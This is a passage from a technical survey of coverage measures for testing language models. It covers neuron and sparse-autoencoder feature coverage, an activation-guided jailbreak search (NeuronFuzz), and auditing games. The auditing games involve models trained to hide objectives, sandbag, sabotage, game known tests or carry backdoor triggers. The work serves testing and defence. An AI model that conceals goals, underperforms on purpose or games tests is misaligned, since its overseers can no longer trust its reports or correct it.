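| Revised version, number of directions (at 64) | 7.65% | 7.94% |
| Revised version, criterion settings (at the defaults) | 7.51% | 4.53% |

Compared with other harmful prompts, jailbreaks added much more coverage, about the same amount or much less, depending on the experiment. In the revised version, the developers varied the settings of all six criteria on Vicuna with both benchmarks. They write that for SFC, TKFC and FIC, the gain from jailbreaks "consistently and substantially exceeds" the gain from other harmful prompts, but their tables show the opposite. Across all six criteria, jailbreaks raised coverage more in four of the 36 combinations of benchmark and fixed setting, equally in three and less in 29.

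Results on the larger Vicuna-13B give RACC some support, with jailbreaks raising the average by 7.88% and other harmful prompts by only 1.40%. But the results for Vicuna-7B vary so much between experiments that a single comparison is not conclusive. Repeated random draws of each suite would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

A coverage criterion isn't necessarily at fault if jailbreaks add less coverage than a varied set of harmful requests, because the successful jailbreaks may all exploit similar weaknesses. But RACC's developers require the criteria to be sensitive to jailbreaks, and their own results show that the criteria meet this requirement only some of the time. There is stronger evidence that RACC responds weakly to harmless prompts, since other harmful prompts added more coverage than harmless ones in every row of the table.

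### Choosing prompts with RACC

The developers also tried RACC on two practical tasks. In the first, *prioritisation*, a tester already has 200 harmful prompts and wants to add useful ones from a large pool. Half of the pool was new harmful prompts, 40% was paraphrases and 10% was harmless instructions. The program kept each prompt that raised coverage by more than a set amount. In the second, *attack sampling*, the aim was to pick out the successful jailbreaks from a pool with equal numbers of successes and failures.

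| Task | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritisation: share of kept prompts that were new and harmful | 70% | 39% | 67% | 50% |
| Attack sampling: share of kept prompts that were successful | 83% | 53% | 71% | 47% |

Choosing at random would give 50% in every column. RACC beat that on both tasks, while the neuron criteria did no better than chance overall and clearly worse on one task. For a team cleaning up a stream of repetitive prompts, this is the most useful result in the work on RACC. But the figures don't show how many good prompts the program threw away, and a strict threshold can give a high percentage by keeping very few prompts.

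The calibration set also partly explains the sampling result. It came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, and the developers filled it with successful jailbreaks first. RACC therefore started with up to 100 examples of what it was meant to find, while the neuron criteria started with none. A fairer comparison would be with a simple classifier trained on the same 100 prompts. If the classifier identified successful jailbreaks equally well, the result would be due to the examples rather than to coverage.

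Nor does the share of successes show how many different weaknesses the chosen jailbreaks exploit.

### Harms missing from the calibration set

RACC measures a suite against the directions in which 100 known prompts differ. If none of those prompts involves fraud, there may be no direction that distinguishes fraud prompts, and a suite without them can still get a high score. Ordinary NC has many weaknesses, but it doesn't depend on a list of harms.

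Even a benchmark with broad categories leaves gaps. One hundred prompts spread over SorryBench's 44 categories would average about two per category. Because the developers took successful jailbreaks first, categories where the model reliably refuses probably have fewer. A new kind of jailbreak would be most surprising in those categories. The developers acknowledge that RACC inherits labelling errors and missing harms from its benchmarks, and list new types of harm and other languages as future work.

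They did test smaller calibration sets, using Vicuna-7B and SorryBench:

| Calibration prompts | Rise for other harmful prompts | Rise for successful jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.71% | 0.73% |
| 20 | 3.70% | 4.56% |
| 50 | 6.04% | 8.31% |
| 100 | 5.76% | 10.20% |

They conclude that 20 prompts give reasonable results and that RACC is robust to the choice of calibration set. The experiment supports the first conclusion for this one model and benchmark, but it does not test the second, because all the calibration prompts came from the same benchmark as the tests.

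The choice of models limits the results further. Two of the three main models, Llama-2 and this version of Vicuna, date from 2023 and are closely related, since Vicuna is a retrained Llama-2. The largest model tested with RACC has 13 billion parameters. Newer models have had different safety training, and their refusals may depend on other layers or on more directions. Outside testers can't check this on models offered only through an online service, because they have no access to the hidden states.

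A developer with access could test RACC's dependence on known harms with fairly little effort. The developer would remove one of SorryBench's 44 categories from both the calibration set and the plain suite, then measure how much coverage rises when prompts from that category are added to the suite. For comparison, the developer would instead add an equal number of new prompts from the remaining categories. If the missing category raised coverage more, RACC could detect a gap in the suite even when the calibration set lacked that kind of harm. Repeating this for all 44 categories would show which kinds of harm RACC fails to detect.

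## Counting learned features instead of neurons

RACC's directions describe only how 100 harmful prompts differ from one another. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network, trained on far more text, that rewrites a language model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*, and many features match a concept that a person can name. A tester who counts features instead of neurons can list many untested concepts by name, which neuron coverage (NC) doesn't allow. In one set of experiments, training examples written to fill such gaps improved a model's performance on several tasks. Nobody has yet shown that test suites with higher feature coverage find more faults, and the feature count has several sources of error.

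### Why a neuron is a poor unit

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents a concept as a direction, meaning a mix of activations across many neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts.

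Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts:

| Prompt about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robbery | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cheating in an exam | 0 | 1.0 |
| Forgery | 0.7 | 0.7 |

One robbery prompt and one cheating prompt activate both neurons, so NC is 100% at a threshold of 0.5, even though no prompt concerns forgery. If thousands of neurons represent tens of thousands of concepts, a small test suite could activate every neuron and leave most of the concepts untested.

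### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

An SAE has two layers. The first computes an activation for every feature, and the second uses those activations to rebuild the hidden state:

feature activation = max(0, bias + sum of (weight × hidden state entry))

reconstruction = biases + sum of (feature activation × feature direction)

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce this loss:

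loss = (squared distance between hidden state and reconstruction) + λ × (sum of feature activations)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each activation by the length of its direction, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

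The SAE learns a separate feature for forgery because this lowers the penalty. With only two features, for robbery and cheating, the SAE can rebuild the forgery state exactly by setting both activations to 0.7, for a penalty of 1.4λ. With a third feature in the direction (0.7, 0.7), it can rebuild the same state using a single activation of about 1, for a penalty of about λ.

In the same example, a prompt about both robbery and cheating might produce (1, 1), which lies in the same direction as forgery, so the two could be confused. Such confusions should be rarer in a real model, where thousands of neurons leave more space between directions.

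Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Millions of features are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have another language model label each one based on the passages that activate it most.

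### From neuron coverage to feature coverage

The definition carries over from NC almost unchanged:

feature coverage = (number of features that exceed a threshold on at least one input) / (number of features counted)

In the example, the robbery and cheating prompts now score 2/3 instead of 100%, and the uncovered feature has a label, "forgery".

Feature coverage should also saturate more slowly than NC on long prompts. One SAE described below allows at most 20 of its 65,536 features to be active on each token. A prompt of 178 tokens, the average length in its training data, can therefore cover at most 3,560 features, or 5.4%.

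The denominator is less clear-cut for features than for neurons. A network has a fixed number of neurons, but developers choose how many features a dictionary contains, and a tester may want to count only the features relevant to a task.

### Finding what benchmarks leave out

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used SAE features to examine ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They call the features concepts, and measure how much each one occurs instead of whether it occurs at all:

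coverage of a concept = (the concept's activation, added up over the benchmark) / (the average of that total over all concepts)

The method first divides each question's activation by its length in tokens, so that long questions don't dominate. Suppose three concepts then have total activations of 6, 3 and 0. Dividing each total by the average, 3, gives coverage of 2, 1 and 0. If the developers add questions that raise the first total to 15, the average rises to 6 and the second concept's coverage falls from 1 to 0.5, even though no questions were removed. The score measures how balanced a benchmark is. It isn't monotonic, so it's a poor way to track progress as tests are added.

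On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method showed very uneven coverage. English Premier League football was among the ten best-covered concepts. The benchmarks together missed 314 concepts, which Bohacek and colleagues give as 1% of the total. Every benchmark except one missed at least 30% of the concepts on its own.

Most of those omissions are harmless. A mathematics benchmark, for example, doesn't need questions about regulation. The researchers therefore had another language model pick out the missing concepts that seemed to belong in each benchmark. SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, lacked a concept labelled "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody". AGIEval, a reasoning benchmark, lacked one about assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively.

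Some of the missing concepts are harder to interpret. One of them, "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", describes something a model does in its answer, but the coverage formula uses the benchmark's input text. Even a question that reliably makes the model ask for more information might not activate the feature before the model starts to reply.

Bohacek and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in the model, by giving each concept a score on each benchmark:

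score for a concept = sum of (score on a question × the concept's activation) / sum of the concept's activations

If a concept's activation is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three questions and the model gets only the second one wrong, the concept scores 0.7. The final score is the average over all benchmarks in which the concept occurs.

Llama did best on concepts related to programming and expressing a commitment to help. It did worst on concepts such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests, keeping professional boundaries, durations, palindromes and addition. Bohacek and colleagues point out that several of these match weaknesses others had already reported, which is some evidence that the method works.

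The conclusion about refusals is weaker. The benchmarks test facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias, so the low score means that Llama often answered such questions wrongly when the "reject" feature was active. It doesn't show that Llama is bad at refusing. A concept that occurs only in a difficult benchmark will also score low, even if the concept has nothing to do with the mistakes.

The scores were stable when the researchers dropped a random 20% of the questions and repeated the analysis 100 times, with a standard deviation of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. They also analysed the benchmarks with the activations and SAE of a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and found similar distributions. Some of the concepts they matched between the two SAEs correspond only loosely. For example, they paired mathematical differentiation in one with numerical values and counts in the other.

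They recommend writing new questions for the missing concepts and then repeating the analysis, but their main experiments stop at finding the gaps.

### Writing examples for the missing features

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, did fill the gaps, though in training data rather than test suites. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 65,536 features on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
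2. Have GPT-4o mini describe each feature from the ten passages that activate it most, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. List the relevant features that a large reference collection activates but the starting data doesn't. These are the missing features.
4. For each missing feature, have Llama write a few examples from the description. Pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
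5. Show Llama both as a guide, have it write more examples, and keep those that activate the feature.

A feature has one activation per token, and they use the largest. For detecting toxic queries, they found 214 missing features and kept 200 new examples. One missing feature activated on questions about whom to rob, and an example written for it was a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour.

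They trained Llama on the new examples and tested it on public benchmarks. The toxicity detection test used 2,853 real user queries, of which 7.33% were toxic. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the detector ranks toxic queries above harmless ones. Random guessing would score about 7%. *Reward modelling* means predicting which of two answers people prefer. For instruction following, the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answer to its own.

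| Task | Baseline | Best competing method | Examples for missing features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity detection (AUPRC) | 38.97% | 58.83% | 62.60% |
| Reward modelling (accuracy) | 62.90% | 72.75% | 76.22% |
| Instruction following (win rate) | 1.80% | 11.06% | 21.26% |

The researchers allotted each competing method the same number of generated training examples. Filling the gaps therefore improved more than just the coverage score.

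The size of the improvement in toxicity detection is less certain. The paper reports the same baseline AUPRC of 38.97% for two training methods: LoRA, which adjusts small matrices added throughout the model, and training only the final classification layer. With the second method, the new examples raised AUPRC to 49.12%, a gain of about 10 percentage points, compared with 24 for LoRA. The lead over the best competitor is more certain, since it is about 3.7 points with both methods.

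There is also some evidence that coverage itself improved performance. With final-layer training, AUPRC was 45.60% when the new examples targeted 30% of the missing features, 46.62% at 60%, and 49.12% at 100%. It also rose with coverage when the researchers held the number of examples at 200, so the gain isn't just due to having more data. But most of the improvement over the baseline came with the first 30%.

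In another comparison, examples written for randomly chosen SAE features scored 50.61%, far below the 62.60% for missing features. If both runs used LoRA, as they probably did, this is strong evidence for targeting missing features. However, the paper says that its toxicity experiments train only the final layer unless stated otherwise, and with that method the missing features scored 49.12%, slightly below the score for random features.

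Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between feature coverage and AUPRC across data sets from different methods, and correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 on their other tasks. These are much higher than the correlations between neuron coverage and faults in image classifiers. But data sets from different methods also differ in style and accuracy, and only one of the methods selected its examples for coverage.

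The paper's coverage figures also seem to use a smaller denominator than its formula, which counts every relevant feature in the reference collection. The figure for toxicity detection, 81.78%, matches 175 out of 214, so the denominator appears to include only the features that the starting data lacked. One of the behaviour tasks had only five such features, so covering one more raised the score by 20 percentage points.

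The method helped much less with reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 0.31 to 1.51 points across three models, and results on a programming benchmark rose by at most 1.53 points. Li and colleagues suggest that features from a single layer are not enough for behaviour that depends on several layers.

For a tester, the main limitation is that the experiments concern training. Examples that teach a model something new don't necessarily reveal its failures, and the researchers didn't compare how many failures different test suites found.

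### What the dictionary leaves out

A coverage score of 100% would mean only that the tests had activated every feature in the dictionary. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) note in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Anthropic believed even its SAE with 34 million features was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. They add that nobody has precisely defined a complete set. A tester therefore can't estimate what share of a model's concepts the dictionary contains.

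A larger dictionary also has more features that never activate. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. A typical test suite is much smaller than 10 million tokens, so it would probably cover less than 35% of the largest dictionary, even if it were very varied. As with dead neurons, the tester should first remove features that no available text activates.

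The SAE also fails to reproduce part of the hidden state. Reconstructions from all three of Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. If two prompts differ only in the part the SAE misses, they get the same feature coverage, even if the model processes them differently.

How much this matters depends on the task. When Li and colleagues raised the number of features their SAE could use per token from 10 to 40, the reconstruction loss fell by about a quarter, but the AUPRC for toxicity detection rose only from 61.62% to 62.89%. The lost activity evidently contained little that was useful for detecting toxicity, but the same may not hold for rarer or subtler behaviour.

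### Features that respond to the wrong text

A feature can count as covered even when no test contains the concept named in its label. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) describes one feature that was active on passages about fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks. The passages may share some pattern of wording, but a label naming one of the topics would mislead a tester who relied on it.

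Weak activations are a more common problem. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. At a threshold of zero, a question about any of these would cover the feature.

The choice of threshold can change the score substantially. The examples that Li and colleagues generated for toxicity detection covered 81.8% of the missing features at a threshold of 0, but only 45.8% at a threshold of 1. If the denominator is 214 in both cases, 77 of the 175 features covered at the lower threshold never had an activation above 1 on these examples. Reporting coverage at several thresholds is therefore as useful for features as it is for neurons.

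### Features that miss the right text

The opposite error is to see a gap where there is none. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's *sensitivity* as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the ten also activated it.

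On Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, but only 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. It also fell as dictionaries widened in all seven other SAE designs tested. A wider dictionary can therefore include more concepts, but at the expense of less reliable features.

A feature with a clear label can still have low sensitivity. Among 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the similar texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor generated texts did not explain these failures. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of actual activating texts.

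One cause is *absorption*. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it incurs a smaller activation penalty by using only the algebra feature on an algebra problem. The mathematics feature then stays inactive, and a benchmark full of algebra can seem to lack mathematics. Related concepts can also split into several narrower features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that, for both reasons, an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent.

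These errors matter most for concepts that a suite hardly tests. If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.86 and the suite contains one relevant prompt, there is a 14% chance of a false gap. With three independent prompts, the chance is only 0.3%. For a feature with a sensitivity of 0.2, the chance with three prompts is still 51%.

The averages may also be too optimistic for safety testing. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were active too rarely to yield 15 examples, and features that needed more context than a short passage provides. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the widest dictionaries. Many dangerous behaviours are rare or depend on a long conversation, so their features would be excluded.

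### Layers and the number of prompts

Each SAE describes the layer whose hidden states it was trained on. Bohacek and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Li and colleagues used layer 16 of the same model. The two SAEs have different features, so 80% coverage in one isn't comparable with 80% in the other. A concept that the model forms only after layer 19 wouldn't appear in either SAE.

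The choice of layer can affect results as well as scores. Li and colleagues found that toxicity detection was 3.46 percentage points better with layer 16 than with layer 24. Bohacek and colleagues leave a systematic test of different layers to future work.

Feature coverage, like NC, rises with the number and length of the prompts. If a feature is active on one prompt in 10,000, a random suite of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of covering it, and a suite of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Even two suites of the same size are comparable only if the tester uses the same SAE for both.

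### Behaviour that the SAE never saw

Training an SAE gives a concept its own feature only if that reduces the loss on the training text. A feature for a concept that never occurs there would not reduce the loss. Rare concepts have a similar problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that developers can improve access to them by changing which texts they sample or how much weight unusual texts get in the loss. But the developers would first need texts that contain those concepts.

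Suppose somebody has tampered with a model's training data so that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. If the developers train an SAE on ordinary conversations, none of which contains the phrase, the SAE's dictionary may have no feature for the phrase or for the hidden behaviour. A test suite could then activate every feature in the dictionary without including the phrase.

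Code coverage doesn't have this problem because its list of lines comes from the source code. In the bus fare program, line 4 counts as uncovered even if no passenger aged 100 or over has ever travelled. An SAE's dictionary is more like a list of the lines that ran during an earlier set of journeys.

Searching for inputs that activate a chosen feature wouldn't help either, because there is no feature to choose. If a test happens to include the phrase, the SAE has to reconstruct the resulting hidden state from features it learned for other things, and the reconstruction may be unusually poor. Testers can measure the reconstruction error for each prompt with almost no extra computation, and a high error may identify inputs worth examining even when they add nothing to coverage.

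## Guiding red-teaming by internal activations

Red-teamers usually judge a prompt by the model's answer. If a model refuses a thousand prompts, the refusals don't show which prompt came closest to working, but the activations may. Activations can also show a tester which features no test has reached. Researchers hope that searches guided by activations will connect behavioural testing to an understanding of the mechanisms that produce the answers. Searches that follow a known safety signal are already very good at finding jailbreaks. There is much less evidence that searching for new internal states uncovers dangerous behaviour that varied prompting would miss.

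### Three ways to steer a search

A search guided by internal activations can reward any new internal state, movement along a direction that researchers have linked to safety, or the activation of one chosen feature. The table compares these searches with one that rewards only variety in the text. A *hit* is a prompt that the search keeps.

| Search | Keeps a prompt if it | Access needed | What a hit shows |
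| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage-guided | produces a state that no earlier prompt produced | Activations | The model entered a new state |
| Safety-guided | weakens an internal sign that the model recognises harm | Activations, usually gradients, and examples of harmful and harmless prompts | A likely jailbreak, which the answer must confirm |
| Feature-targeted | activates the chosen feature more strongly and still reads naturally | Activations, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), usually gradients | A kind of text to which the feature responds |
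| Text variety | succeeds and differs from earlier prompts | The model's answers | A failure, possibly of a familiar kind in new words |

Only the last search works on a model that testers can reach solely through an online service.

### Rewarding any new state

Coverage-guided search alters prompts and keeps those that raise coverage, as fuzzers for image models do with images. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) tries this on language models, starting from 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. It uses only neuron coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage, because these take the least computation on a large model.

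A hit of this kind is weak evidence of failure by itself, because a prompt in an unusual mix of languages may activate new neurons and still get a good answer. The study therefore measures failures separately, by the share of adversarial inputs on classification tasks and by the change in BLEU, a score that compares generated text with a reference. Both measures require a known right answer, which a tester looking for unforeseen behaviour doesn't have.

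Coverage feedback helped Zhou and colleagues find jailbreaks, but their search started from known ones. RACC only selected jailbreaks from an existing pool.

### Following a safety signal

*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's activations. The classifier outputs an *alarm score*, which is close to 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The search tries different wordings around a harmful request, prefers those that lower the score, and has the model write an answer only at the end.

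The idea came from coverage-guided fuzzing, but the search isn't a coverage method, because it gives a prompt no credit for producing new activations unless the alarm also falls.

Wang, Wei and colleagues found that a classifier like this can learn to detect the phrasing of harmful prompts instead of their harmfulness. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by placing harmful and harmless requests inside the same surrounding text, and by keeping only neurons whose link with harm persists across 100 resamplings of the training data. The two kinds of request still come from different collections, so differences in phrasing could remain.

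They tested the alarm on 4,000 disguised harmful requests per model. On all five models, successful jailbreaks had lower average scores (0.49 to 0.63) than failed ones (0.91 to 0.97). On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, only 0.35% of the requests succeeded, so its average for successes comes from 14 prompts. For each of the three models with enough successes, the researchers sorted the prompts by score into ten groups of 400. The rank correlation between a group's score and its success rate was between −0.93 and −0.98. Averaging within groups hides most of the variation between prompts, so the score must predict a single prompt's outcome less reliably than it predicts a group's success rate.

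As a search signal, it worked well. The table gives the share of 100 harmful questions for which each method found at least one jailbreak:

| Model | Best competing method | NeuronFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48% | 96% |

NeuronFuzz's advantage is largest on the two models that resist jailbreaks best, where answers alone provide almost no information to guide a search. An older fuzzer that judges every answer needed 180 to 304 answers per discovery, while NeuronFuzz needed one. However, a method in which one language model refines prompts for another took less time per discovery than NeuronFuzz on three of the five models.

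Two automatic judges checked the answers, and people settled any disagreements, so a confirmed hit is a real failure. The model's internal sign of harm was weaker than usual in these cases, which may help explain why it failed. To show that the weaker sign caused the failure, the researchers would have to restore it and see whether the model refused again.

The search can only find the kinds of failure that the alarm detects. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model to favour one country's interests. A question about trade policy isn't harmful, so it doesn't set off the alarm, and the search has no alarm signal to lower.

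Prompts found on one model often work on others. Xu and colleagues' prompts succeeded 44.1% of the time on average against six models that they could query only through an online service. Outside testers and attackers can therefore get some of the benefit of activation-guided search without access to the internals of the model they are targeting.

### Finding text for an unexplained feature

Feature-targeted search starts inside the model and works back to the text:

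1. Choose a feature that the tests haven't activated, or whose label doesn't make sense.
2. Take a short text and replace individual tokens.
3. Keep versions that activate the feature more strongly and still read like natural language.
4. Read the results and guess what the feature responds to.
5. Write ordinary prompts of that kind and examine the model's answers.

Most of the research concerns steps 2 and 3. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) adapted a method for finding jailbreaks and added a reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability. It points out that the computation required grows with every feature investigated, while a single scan of a large text collection can provide examples for thousands of features.

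Searching for each feature separately is slow when the dictionary is large. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) needed about 80 seconds per feature on one graphics processor, using Gemma 2 2B, a small model. At that rate, a dictionary of 65,536 features would take two months, and one of 34 million would take 86 years. Testers would do better to scan existing text first and search only for the features that remain unexplained.

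A successful search can correct a misleading label. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared several search methods on 205 features. The best methods produced reasonably fluent text that activated the feature more strongly than the best example from a training corpus in 95% to 97% of cases. One feature's label misled GPT-4o when the model was asked to write an activating text, but the search showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1". Another feature seemed, based on its examples, to respond to recent celebrities, but the search found that famous people from the past activated it even more strongly.

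A failed search is harder to interpret, because a single search that finds no text to activate a feature may have got stuck. Cardoso and colleagues ran an existing gradient-based method several times from the same starting text, and the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation in the dataset. Gradients are also a poor guide to which token to try. Tokens with good and bad gradients gave improvements about equally often, although some of the largest improvements came from tokens with promising gradients.

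### Seeking variety in the text alone

Red-teamers can search for new wording without access to activations. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes two common approaches: building a broad collection of different prompts and rewarding an attacking model for novelty. It adds a third, which retrains the target model after each round to resist the prompts that worked, so the attacker has to search for different ones. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the variety of attacks alongside their success rate, because repeated training can reduce that variety.

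Attacks that are worded differently may still exploit the same weakness. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers trained to produce varied attacks could do so by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of attacks they hadn't seen stopped rising during training. *PIPETTE* therefore adds a reward for strategies missing from a growing dictionary, which is a coverage criterion for attacks instead of activations.

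Hidden states could help here, because two prompts with little wording in common may produce almost the same state. But a search that rewards new states could also end up favoring odd text, which can produce them without revealing a new weakness. Text-based methods also keep improving. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model through large-scale self-play and reports successful attacks on every model it trained against. A search guided by hidden states has to outperform attackers like this one, not just random rewording.

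### What internals added in auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides a problem in a model and another tries to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, the game can show whether access to internals helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score its answers and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered it.

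Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and inspect its features. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes interpretability tools and a search through the training data as "key to winning". In one example, an agent saw signs in a model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. The researchers had used the game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

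*AuditBench* makes the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the best three tools. Those three tools had another model write many varied prompts and needed no access to activations.

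Whether access to internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

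Some of the models criticized AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. On one such model, the agent detected this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But two tools that had another model write varied prompts each succeeded in 15 runs.

In another case, the SAE identified a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of writing code that passes only known tests. The agent asked general questions about programming and never found the behaviour. Finding the right feature therefore helps only if the investigator can turn it into the right question.

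None of this directly tests a search for unvisited states. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* covered only the features active on 50 general prompts, and didn't search for text that would activate others. It shows that knowing which features are active can help in choosing what to ask, but a study of guided search would also have to compare unvisited features with features chosen at random.

The UK AI Security Institute set a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Investigators received five models, two of which hid their abilities by underperforming on purpose, a behaviour called *sandbagging*. They looked for signs of deception using *probes*, simple classifiers that read hidden states. The probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, which had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, and did much better than transcripts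 or prompting. But they also wrongly flagged harmless models with odd habits, such as using double negatives. The investigators classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models.

Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after learning the answers, when relevant features are much easier to recognise. They found SAEs promising but had no strong evidence that using them would have won the game.

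In a follow-up, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their aims, so the result doesn't show that the same audit would catch a model that does conceal them.

### Four conditions for joining behaviour to mechanism

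Guided search can connect a model's behaviour to its mechanisms only if four conditions hold:

1. The units that the search counts track behaviour.
2. Real inputs can reach the unvisited states.
3. The dangerous behaviour shows up as a gap.
4. An oracle recognises the behaviour when it appears.

NeuronFuzz nearly meets the requirement about units, since its alarm score tracks jailbreaks. An SAE feature is less dependable because it may activate on unrelated text or fail to activate on relevant text. Even a feature that is always active during bad behaviour may not cause it. A red-teamer could check by switching the feature off, as Xie and colleagues did with critical neurons. If this removes the behaviour without changing other answers, the feature is part of the mechanism behind it.

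Searches for inputs that reach a given internal state tend to produce strange text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that optimized prompts consist mostly of punctuation and rare nouns, and that a small subset of a model's activations clearly distinguishes them from natural text. A state reached this way may never occur in ordinary use. This hardly matters for an attack, because attackers can submit whatever they like, but testers who want to predict what a model will do for ordinary users need natural text that reaches the same state.

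Rewarding fluency helps, but doesn't ensure that the text means what the tester intended. In one of Graham and colleagues' tasks, a search had to change a story so that experts would call a healthcare plan "rash". The search inserted words about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely, but in its medical sense.

The AI regulation case in *AuditBench* counts against the idea that dangerous behaviour shows up as a gap in coverage. The features that revealed the behaviour were active on general prompts, so a coverage score would have counted them as covered. Their activation was the useful clue, and a search that rewards only unvisited features would have missed it.

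An oracle can also misread obvious evidence. One *AuditBench* model became steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Sandbagging is even harder to detect, because a wrong answer from a model that is hiding its ability can look just like an ordinary mistake. Taylor and colleagues had more success with retraining, in which one correct demonstration brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model. Retraining sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

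### A trigger made of common features

Suppose somebody trains a model to insert a security flaw into code only when a request concerns payments, comes from a hospital and is in Portuguese. A large test suite contains many examples of each of these common conditions. It may therefore reach 100% feature coverage, activating all three corresponding features and every other feature in the dictionary, without triggering the flaw, because no single prompt combines the three conditions.

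With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. To see what this means for testing, suppose that each feature is active on 1% of prompts, independently of the others:

| | One feature | Pair | Triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of combinations | 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 166,616,670,000 |
| Prompts that contain a given one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
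| Chance that a suite of 10,000 prompts contains it | nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |
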